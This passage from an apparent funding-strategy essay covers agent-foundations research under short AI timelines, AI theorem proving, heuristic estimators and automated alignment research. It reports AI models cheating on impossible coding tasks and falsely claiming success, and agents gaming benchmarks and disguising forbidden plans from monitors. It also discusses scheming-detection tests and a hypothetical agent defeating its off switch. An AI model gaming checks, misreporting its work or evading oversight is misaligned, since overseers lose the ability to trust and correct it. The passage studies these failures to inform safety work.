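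Thane Ruthenis raised a more serious problem for Wentworth's plan, which is that companies might stop selling their best models, or sell them only to large, vetted customers, once those models became too useful for cyberattacks. If progress also accelerated, a 90-day lead could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released four years apart. The evidence since then is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Moonshot model came second on an independent index of public models, and that Moonshot promised to let anyone download it. But according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that governments should be able to block releases. Ruthenis wanted a friendly organisation to arrange early access with a company and share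 it with trusted alignment researchers. A funder could start on that now, since it costs little and helps with any of the six problems.

### Whether the AI would do it well

Charbel-Raphaël, another participant, guessed that short timelines make this kind of research about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time that could go to policy or to making existing systems safer, but how much is lost depends on who does the work. An experienced safety engineer who switches to decision theory gives up a lot of safety work, while a mathematician who would otherwise study algebraic geometry gives up none.

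Charbel-Raphaël also worried that today's foundations may be wrong, and that AI systems starting from them would then entrench the mistake. It might be better to give these systems less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification. This is a good reason to give them questions, tests and known failures, and to be careful about giving them a favourite answer. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, because the argument's conclusion is that theorists should carry on with what they already do. The argument could still be right, but a funder should get estimates from people who have nothing to gain from it.

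A commenter called Haiku rejected the whole plan, arguing that the AI people hope to use as a research assistant is misaligned, that AI is becoming less corrigible as it grows more powerful, and that safety research could not outpace capabilities research even from an equal start. Haiku would work on governance instead. Lifland and colleagues share part of this worry, since they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

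The strength of this objection depends on what people ask the AI to do. If human researchers have already settled the definitions, they can have an AI they don't trust write the proofs, because a proof checker will catch any false ones. The checker won't detect a misleading definition, so they cannot safely leave the definitions to such an AI.

### If there are ten years

A deliberate slowdown could also delay hand-over well past the shortest forecasts. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The concrete proposals so far are modest. Amodei's plan includes a pause of 60 to 90 days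 before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, which would add months rather than a decade. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, but does not predict, a ten-year delay in which the American and Chinese governments act to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Progress may also slow without an agreement. In the discussion of Nesov's post, David Manheim argued that superintelligence could be a long way off even if an early form of general AI arrives soon, and that aligning the early form might not solve the later problem. He thought people were treating their most likely scenario as certain and so undervaluing research that would be useful in the others. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

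In a ten-year scenario, researchers could complete several steps that depend on each other, train newcomers, and use AI assistants at least as good as today's throughout. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much one's work would achieve in it. Experienced researchers who can start immediately probably achieve the most if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027. Funders may achieve more if that happens around 2035, because spending large sums well takes time. Some work for longer timelines has to start now, probably including training people who can judge definitions.

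### One problem with three hand-over dates

Suppose a theory of trust in successors needs four steps, completed in order, and one team works on it. Each year the team has a 20% chance of completing the next step, so it would need 20 years on average to finish all four. A funder can pay the team to start now or a year from now. The value of the coming year's work is how much starting now, rather than in a year, raises the chance of a usable answer in time.

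If AI cannot continue the work after hand-over, only a finished theory has value. If AI can continue, suppose, using invented numbers, that it has a 5% chance of finishing in time when humans have completed no steps, and that each completed step doubles the chance, to 10%, 20% and then 40%.

| Hand-over in | AI cannot continue: start later | Start now | Gain | AI can continue: start later | Start now | Gain |
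|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 point |
| 3 years | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.4 points |
| 10 years | 8.6% | 12.1% | 3.5 points | 25.3% | 29.4% | 4.1 points |

With hand-over in one year, the team has a 20% chance of completing a step that raises the AI's chance by five percentage points, for an expected gain of one point. With ten years and no help from AI, the coming year matters only if the team would finish exactly three steps without it. The probability of that is 17.6%, and the extra year then gives a 20% chance of completing the last step, for an expected gain of 3.5 points.

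The original objection is correct if AI cannot continue the work, because people who complete one step a year cannot finish four steps in three years. If AI can continue it, even one year of work has some value. With ten years, AI's ability to continue the work adds only about half a point to the gain, because humans then have a fair chance of finishing alone.

A more capable AI does not always make human work more valuable. If the AI had a 30% chance of finishing the theory regardless of how many steps remained, the coming year's work would add nothing if the hand-over came in one or three years, and 2.5 percentage points if it came in ten. Nesov's argument therefore holds only if the AI is good enough to finish the theory but does noticeably better with human guidance.

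If there is a 25% chance that the team's first step is a mistake that prevents the AI from succeeding, the gain with hand-over in one year falls from 1 point to 0.5. If that chance is 50%, the gain disappears. If the step is sound but there is only a 40% chance that somebody runs the research on an AI that can be trusted with it, the gain is 0.4 points with hand-over in one year and 3.7 with hand-over in ten, a ratio close to Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten.

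A funder who assigns probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% to hand-over in one, three and ten years would expect an average gain of 1.8 points if AI can continue the work and 0.7 if it cannot. The ten-year case accounts for nearly half of the 1.8 points and all of the 0.7, despite its 20% probability. The same team can prepare for all three dates by writing up each step as soon as it is complete, in a form an AI could use, and training a few successors along the way.

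## Which parts of the work AI can do

A team that hopes AI will continue its work later can also use AI now, though it helps with some steps much more than others. Theoretical research usually starts when someone notices a problem, for example that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Researchers then choose definitions, such as what counts as accepting shutdown, and state a conjecture, perhaps that no agent of a certain kind can accept shutdown and still pursue its goal well. They try to prove or refute it, then judge whether the result applies to real systems. By late 2026 AI was superhuman at proving theorems, and it often helped people find patterns and conjectures. There is much less evidence that it can choose good definitions or judge what a theorem means for a real system.

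### Proving conjectures

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

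The largest batch of results came from OpenAI on 6 October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. About one problem in eleven led to a paper, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent perhaps $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

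Agent foundations borrows most of its mathematics from logic and theoretical computer science, because its agents are often programs that reason about other programs. AI is also strong in these fields. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of October results in theoretical computer science alone. One concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how closely a computer can approximate answers to hard problems.

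Some observers thought AI's strength was narrower than this. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) divided AI's advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. In the later record, counterexamples make up only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. djbinder found that they make up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

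The point about known techniques has held up better. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reported that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use one of his favourite tricks. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another. Sauer added that human mathematicians also tend to reuse a few tricks. Still, a funder can be more confident about a conjecture that existing methods might settle than about one that seems to need a new concept.

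AI can also check and repair very long arguments. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the mistakes they found in the published proof were minor, but 34 departures from the published record needed real attention. The team gave the agents a good starting point, a blueprint that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

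### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks every logical step. Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the 43.1 million lines and read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. This works well when mathematicians already agree on the definitions. One of OpenAI's October results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page proof, but its statement takes nine lines of Lean. Those lines use the standard definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a misleading statement. Agent foundations has few agreed definitions to put in such a library.

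Even a short question about whole numbers can be misstated. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked about three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, no two of which share a factor. Is every large integer a sum of different products of their powers, where no product divides another? The usual wording allows all three numbers to equal 1, in which case the only product is 1 and the answer is trivially no. Snyder, who runs an AI system that attempts open problems in Lean, published a proof for numbers greater than 1 and labelled that version the "IntendedStatement". Lean would also have accepted a refutation of the original wording.

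The same thing can happen with a definition of safety. Suppose a researcher calls an agent safe if it halts within a second whenever someone presses its off switch. An agent that glues the switch in place meets this definition, because nobody can press the switch and the condition never applies. AI could write a valid Lean proof that this agent is safe, but to notice the mistake, someone has to remember that the switch was meant to let people stop the agent.

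People did a good deal of this work before AI's recent successes. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, found some of them ambiguous and had to work out the most sensible version of each. The collection Left to Solve offers AI agents 57,410 open problems, but only 1,939 (about 3%) have a statement in Lean. When OpenAI published its October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Experts can check this fairly easily for a famous problem in number theory, but a new definition of corrigibility has no original to be compared with.

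### Finding patterns, conjectures and definitions

AI has found examples in which mathematicians recognised interesting things they weren't looking for. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes an experiment from October 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and gradually improves them. Five mathematicians wanted to maximise a quantity connected with the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines overnight. One of the mathematicians, Jordan Ellenberg, saw that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. On closer study, the group discovered large higher-dimensional cubes that nobody had noticed in 50 years of work on the subject.

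Ravi Vakil and two colleagues divided the work differently in a paper from January 2026. They asked an AI system to prove a simple case of a problem in geometry. Its proof revealed a structure that helped them guess the general theorem and sketch an argument for it. The AI then filled in the details. AI can also produce conjectures in bulk, as Levine's repository of generated open problems shows. Fewer people have tested whether it can identify which are worth proving.

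John Wentworth, who advised theorists to practise working with AI, reported in 2026 that his collaborator David Lorell tried to hand something to a language model about once a day. The models were most useful when they could find a known fact relevant to the pair's work. Occasionally a model combined a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, and models often wrote useful code. On anything new, they almost always strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. The two were still testing Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were clearly better at the things earlier models already did fairly well.

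This is the experience of two people using models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced, so it could already be too pessimistic. But it fits Resolution's announcement of its plans, in which the founders suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and thought models certainly lacked the best researchers' judgement about what to prove. The autumn's results are only weak evidence against this view, because people had already refined the statements of most of those problems.

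Fast proofs can still speed up the search for definitions. Mathematicians often discover that a definition is wrong by deriving something absurd from it. A researcher can now propose a definition of trust in a successor, ask AI agents to prove what follows from it, and revise it the next day if it implies that an agent must trust every successor. The researcher still has to recognise that this consequence is absurd, but the same round might have taken a graduate student months.

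### Errors that reviewers would miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on whether a crisp task, such as a proof, was done correctly. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding which line of research deserves more resources or what a test on a weak model shows about a much stronger one.

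Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI does the research needed to align the next. At every stage, people and AI together estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI doing the research isn't scheming, but argue that the estimate could still be disastrously wrong, either because individual results contain errors or because someone combines correct results badly.

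AI's errors may be harder to find than human researchers' errors, for several reasons. If developers train AI to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will also be mistakes that no human would make, so nobody will think to look for them. For example, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. AI will also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of its arguments may eventually use concepts that people cannot follow.

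Combining results is difficult because they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten tests would each miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten tests miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose the tests all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong in a way that makes every test miss. The chance that all ten miss the model is then about 10%, a million times higher, though each test looks as good as before. Research by copies of one model is especially likely to share assumptions.

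Most sciences correct their errors eventually. In the nineteenth century, for example, it was widely believed among physicists that light travels through a medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct an error in time, because people could rely on a wrong estimate and deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

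There is good evidence that AI makes errors of this kind, but weaker evidence that these errors will become very hard to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can catch these errors fairly easily, so their main claim is a prediction about harder work.

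For agent foundations, the argument applies much more to definitions than to proofs. A kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how convincing it looks, so an AI gains nothing by making a false one persuasive. But an AI trained on human approval may well propose definitions that sound right to reviewers and fail in cases they don't consider. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train AI for such work, both incomplete. Developers could train it on similar tasks that people can check, but they would struggle to tell whether the skill carries over to tasks people can't check. They could also split a hard judgement into easier ones, but some parts would still require judgement, and nobody has a satisfactory method for recombining answers that depend on one another.

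### Automated research on measurable failures

AI does much better when people have already chosen a good measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this in August on ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. The agents read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

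Each score measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the model started at 40% on a benchmark and reached 70%, the method closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another has an ordinary average of 26%, but a geometric mean of only 10%. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.

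The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and did better than no training in almost all separate simulated conversations. But when the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The agents needed people to choose several good measures of the same failure, which is the empirical counterpart of choosing a definition.

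For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. For problems like these, human time is probably better spent on the measures than on suggesting methods.

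The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In about two-thirds of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. Others tried to imitate the benchmarks in their training data or to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

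Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cite Bowkis and colleagues on other failures, so the two papers are compatible. The experiment also suggests that neglected problems may be harder for agents because they rely on existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods belonged to one family that builds on earlier published work, and in a single trial, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Agents working on tiling would have far less literature to start from, and much of it records approaches that failed.

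### Proofs and experiments as separate filters

Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who with Bowkis and Buhl wrote the warning about automated alignment, also helped found Resolution, which is investing heavily in automated research. Resolution argues that theory makes automation easier because proofs and experiments catch different kinds of false progress. An experiment can show that a real network doesn't meet a theorem's assumptions. A proof can cover cases that no experiment tested, and a failed attempt at a proof may point to the case where a method breaks.

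Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI produces 100 proposals, ten of them good, and that two filters, experiments and then proofs, each pass every good proposal and 20% of the bad ones. After the experiments, ten good proposals and 18 bad ones remain. If the proofs catch different errors, they cut the 18 to about four, and most of the surviving proposals are good. But if all 18 passed the experiments because of a bad definition that the proofs also use, the proofs may remove none of them. Resolution's argument therefore works only if the two filters fail for different reasons. Its plan to have models from different families check one another's work should help a little, though those models may have learned the same mistaken ideas from the same literature.

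Resolution's founders wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they expect their theories to describe simplified systems, so even a formal proof will leave room for further tests. They expect their early automation to resemble ordinary programming with AI agents, with people and machines building something large together, more than an unattended run through a list of conjectures. They aren't confident that it will work in time. Their case is strongest for problems where a theory would make predictions about trained networks. It is much weaker for logical counterfactuals, because it is hard to see what experiment could disprove a theory of them.

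### A test for sorting tasks

Most of the six problems include some tasks that AI agents can do and others that they can't, so a funder should sort tasks instead of whole problems. A task is ready for a team of agents if it has a fixed statement that means what its authors intended. One way to check the meaning is to give a second researcher only the formal statement and ask them to explain it in ordinary words. If the explanation doesn't match the original question, the statement needs more work.

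The task also needs a check that the agents cannot influence. Lean provides one for proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems for which a purpose-built program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody has found one, but a computer could check a candidate almost instantly.

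Before a long run, the team should have agents spend a few hours testing the statement itself by looking for trivial proofs, trivial refutations and absurd examples that satisfy the definitions, such as the agent with the glued switch. Someone should also name the training or deployment decision that the answer would change.

| Task | How to check the result | What to give the agents |
|---|---|---|
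| Prove or refute a conjecture with an agreed Lean statement | Proof checker | The whole task |
| Find an agent that meets a proposed definition of safety but is plainly dangerous | A person inspects the example | The search |
| Find known results that bear on a new idea | A person reads the original source | The search |
| Say what a goal means after the agent's model of the world changes | No reliable check yet | Rough drafts and tests of their consequences |
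| Decide whether a theorem applies to a trained network | Experiments on each assumption, then human judgement | The experiments |

A team also needs enough conjectures worth proving to justify a run, and someone has to write them first. OpenAI's model produced a result on 9.3% of the problems it attempted. If a team's conjectures were as hard as those problems and the outcomes were independent, three conjectures would give it a 25% chance of at least one result, and 30 would give it about a 95% chance.

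## Logical uncertainty and heuristic arguments

Logical uncertainty probably has more precise questions ready for AI agents to work on than any of the other five problems. This is a recent change. MIRI's researchers asked what probabilities a reasoner with limited time should assign to mathematical statements. Researchers now mostly ask how to estimate what a neural network will do without running it millions of times, and they can test their answers on a computer.

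The original difficulty is that the rules of probability require a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from its beliefs. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that this includes the output of every program that eventually halts, because Peano Arithmetic can prove what that output is. But real reasoners often need an opinion about a computation precisely because they lack the computing resources to run it.

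### Prices for unproved statements

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI replaced the impossible demand with one a computer can meet. They treat a statement's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Every day the reasoner must buy or sell shares at its current prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited sum. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

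Suppose that each day the reasoner prices the claim that a new distant digit of pi is a 7, always at 12 cents. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells one share a day gains two cents a day on average, and the total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor must therefore move its prices towards 10 cents, unless an efficient trader could find a pattern in the digits. Now suppose that a slow program prints an even number on every input, though nobody has proved that it always will. A trader can buy "the next output is even" every day, so the price must climb towards $1, often long before the reasoner could run the program on that input. The same criterion makes a logical inductor trust its own future reasoning, which matters for the problem of trust in successors.

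The main problem *Logical Induction* left unsolved is speed. The theory rules out unlimited profits but allows a trader to make a million dollars and then stop, so a logical inductor's prices can be badly wrong on any particular day. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe simulates a growing number of traders and searches for prices that none of them can exploit, which takes far too long for practical use. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) promises that an inductor will learn from experience "given enough time to think". Like Shannon's complete tree of chess moves, the theory describes good reasoning in principle, but a developer who has to decide this month whether a network is safe can't use it.

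Paul Christiano, who wrote a technical report on logical uncertainty for MIRI in 2014, later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that approaches the problem differently. A logical inductor relies heavily on track records, since a trader profits by spotting patterns in past answers. But a track record is poor evidence about a network that behaves well in every test and badly when it receives a rare signal. The centre therefore wants estimates that are based on how a computation works but don't need the certainty of a proof.

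### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a common practice in number theory. When number theorists can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, they multiply the two to estimate the probability of both, and revise the estimate if they later notice a connection. This kind of reasoning is a *heuristic argument*.

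Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. We can estimate how many pairs there are below a million using the prime number theorem, which implies that a random number below *N* is prime with probability roughly 1/ln *N*. For a million, this is 1/13.8, or about 7.2%. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/(ln *N*)², or 0.52%, which gives 5,239 pairs.

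This estimate can be improved by adding up 1/(ln x)² over the whole range instead of using the value at the end, because primes are more common among smaller numbers. It should also account for how x being prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. A prime larger than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is divisible by 3. So x + 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being divisible by 3, compared with 2/3 for a random number, and the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. Every larger prime requires a similar but smaller correction.

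| What the estimate takes into account | Pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Independence, with one density for the whole range | 5,239 |
| Primes are more common among smaller numbers | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the true count, and it needs no list of twin primes. A proof would have to rule out every other possible connection between the two events, which is much harder. The table also shows why Christiano and colleagues don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. The correction for divisibility by 2 is sound, but by itself it makes the estimate much worse.

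A heuristic argument can also fail completely. The first step would equally predict 5,239 pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, and the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one number in every such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that such a probability covers only luck, such as a stretch of numbers with unusually few primes, and not the possibility that somebody will notice a connection that overturns the estimate.

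They want to build a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess. It would resemble a proof checker, but it would always give an answer and revise it as new arguments came in. Simple designs fail. For example, suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 but too complicated to analyse, and an estimator returns the midpoint of the range in which a quantity provably lies. It gives ½ for the product AB, though ¼ is more sensible. It also gives ½ for A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

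Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimates should add up correctly, and an irrelevant argument should not change them. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. Two of the properties were informal, because nobody had defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

### Matching random sampling

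The Alignment Research Center now has a measurable target, which is to compete with *Monte Carlo sampling*, the usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour. This method runs the network on random inputs and averages the results, so it works badly for rare events. The centre's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds for one input in a million and the network's structure makes them independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this out just by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who understood the structure could measure the three conditions separately with about three million.

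The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An estimator's accuracy therefore depends on how well the accompanying explanation captures the network's structure.

The centre's *Matching Sampling Principle* is a conjecture about when good explanations exist. For every network architecture, it holds, there is an estimator that takes a network's weights and a short explanation of their structure and estimates the network's average output at least as well as sampling could in the same time. If the estimator has time for 1/ε² runs of the network, its squared error should be at most

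ε² × (variance of the network's output),

which is the average squared error of sampling with that many runs. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and as hard for a person to read, since only the estimator has to use it.

As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The centre closes it by giving the network an extra input, the context, chosen at random after the explanation is complete. On average over contexts, the estimator must then do as well as sampling. In a "train and explain" version, a second program watches the training and writes the explanation in about the time training takes. If this version worked, developers would pay up to twice as much for training.

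The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term the centre has not managed to define formally. The centre's rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network's average output over 2ⁿ possible inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. A sampling estimator then estimates the average as 1, while a mechanistic one estimates it as 100/2ⁿ until it is given a reason why the other outputs should also be 1.

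The centre believes that such a reason always exists, a view it calls the *no-coincidence principle*. Under this principle, any computation that behaves in a way a heuristic argument makes extremely unlikely has some structure that explains the behaviour. Suppose a circuit should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. Running it on 10,000 samples is enough to reveal the discrepancy. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which could be included in an explanation. Or perhaps only ten input bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include which ten bits matter, and the estimator can check the combinations itself.

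An estimator that only matched sampling would be of little use for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens on one input in a billion, the average squared error of an estimate from a million samples is 10⁻¹⁵. Ignoring the network and always estimating a probability of zero would give a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. The centre hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks contain so much structure. Nobody has shown this, and the safety case depends on it more than on the principle itself.

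### An example with prime factors

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal account, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimator with the question of how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The Liouville function, written λ(*i*), equals +1 when the count for the number *i* is even and −1 when the count is odd, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate its average, S, over these numbers.

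Suppose you check *m* = 1,000 numbers, of which 540 have an even number of factors and 460 an odd number. The values of λ you have seen add up to 80. The two estimates are:

sampling: 80 / 1,000 = 0.08

mechanistic: 80 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000007

The sampling estimator divides by *m* because it assumes the unchecked numbers are similar to the checked ones. The mechanistic estimator instead assumes heuristically that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number reveals nothing about its value at another. The best guess for λ at every unchecked number is therefore still 0, and the 80 is a known contribution to a sum of more than a billion terms. You can even choose the 1,000 numbers at random, as long as you don't treat them as representative.

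If both assumptions are right, the sampling estimate is typically off by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, and the mechanistic estimate by about 1/√2³⁰, or 0.00003. But if λ were actually +1 everywhere, sampling would give the exact answer, while the mechanistic estimate would be almost 0 until somebody explained the pattern.

Mathematicians proved long ago that the average of λ tends to 0. The centre's account says that the independence of different values is unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. Alpöge proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

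The Riemann hypothesis gives a strong bound on the sum. For every δ > 0 there is a constant *C* such that, for every *N*,

|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(*N*)| ≤ C × N^(½ + δ).

After dividing by *N*, the average must shrink almost as fast as 1/√*N*, the rate for independent coin tosses. The bound doesn't specify *C*, so it guarantees nothing about 2³⁰ in particular, but it strongly supports starting from zero when *N* is large.

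It also implies a weak form of independence. S² is the average of λ(*i*)λ(*j*) over all pairs of numbers up to *N*, so if S is close to 0, the values at two randomly chosen numbers are almost uncorrelated. This is enough to estimate the sum. But the hypothesis doesn't imply that the values at neighbouring numbers, such as λ(*i*) and λ(*i* + 1), are uncorrelated in the long run. That is part of Chowla's conjecture, and nobody appears to have published a full proof by early December 2026. An estimator for a quantity that depends on neighbouring values would still rest on an unproved assumption.

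### Estimating a network's output

The centre's best results concern *multilayer perceptrons*, a simple kind of neural network. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed function to each sum, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The length of the list is the network's *width*. The task is to estimate the network's average output when its inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution, or bell curve.

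The method, *cumulant propagation*, tracks a summary of the whole distribution through the layers instead of tracking individual inputs. The summary consists of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances, which measure how much quantities vary, and covariances, which measure how they vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all 0.

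The user first chooses *K*, the highest order of cumulant to keep. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs. At each set of weighted sums, it uses simple algebra to compute the new cumulants from the old ones. At each ReLU, the exact calculation is too hard, so the algorithm approximates ReLU by a sum of polynomials suited to the normal distribution, drops the small terms and computes the new cumulants from the rest. After the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulants as its estimate of the average output.

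A tiny network shows where the error comes from. Suppose two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, pass through ReLU. Each result has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The next layer subtracts one result from the other and applies ReLU again. The difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682, so if it followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high because the difference doesn't follow a bell curve. It is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. In a wide network, each sum has hundreds of terms, which usually brings it much closer to a bell curve, and higher cumulants can correct much of the remaining error.

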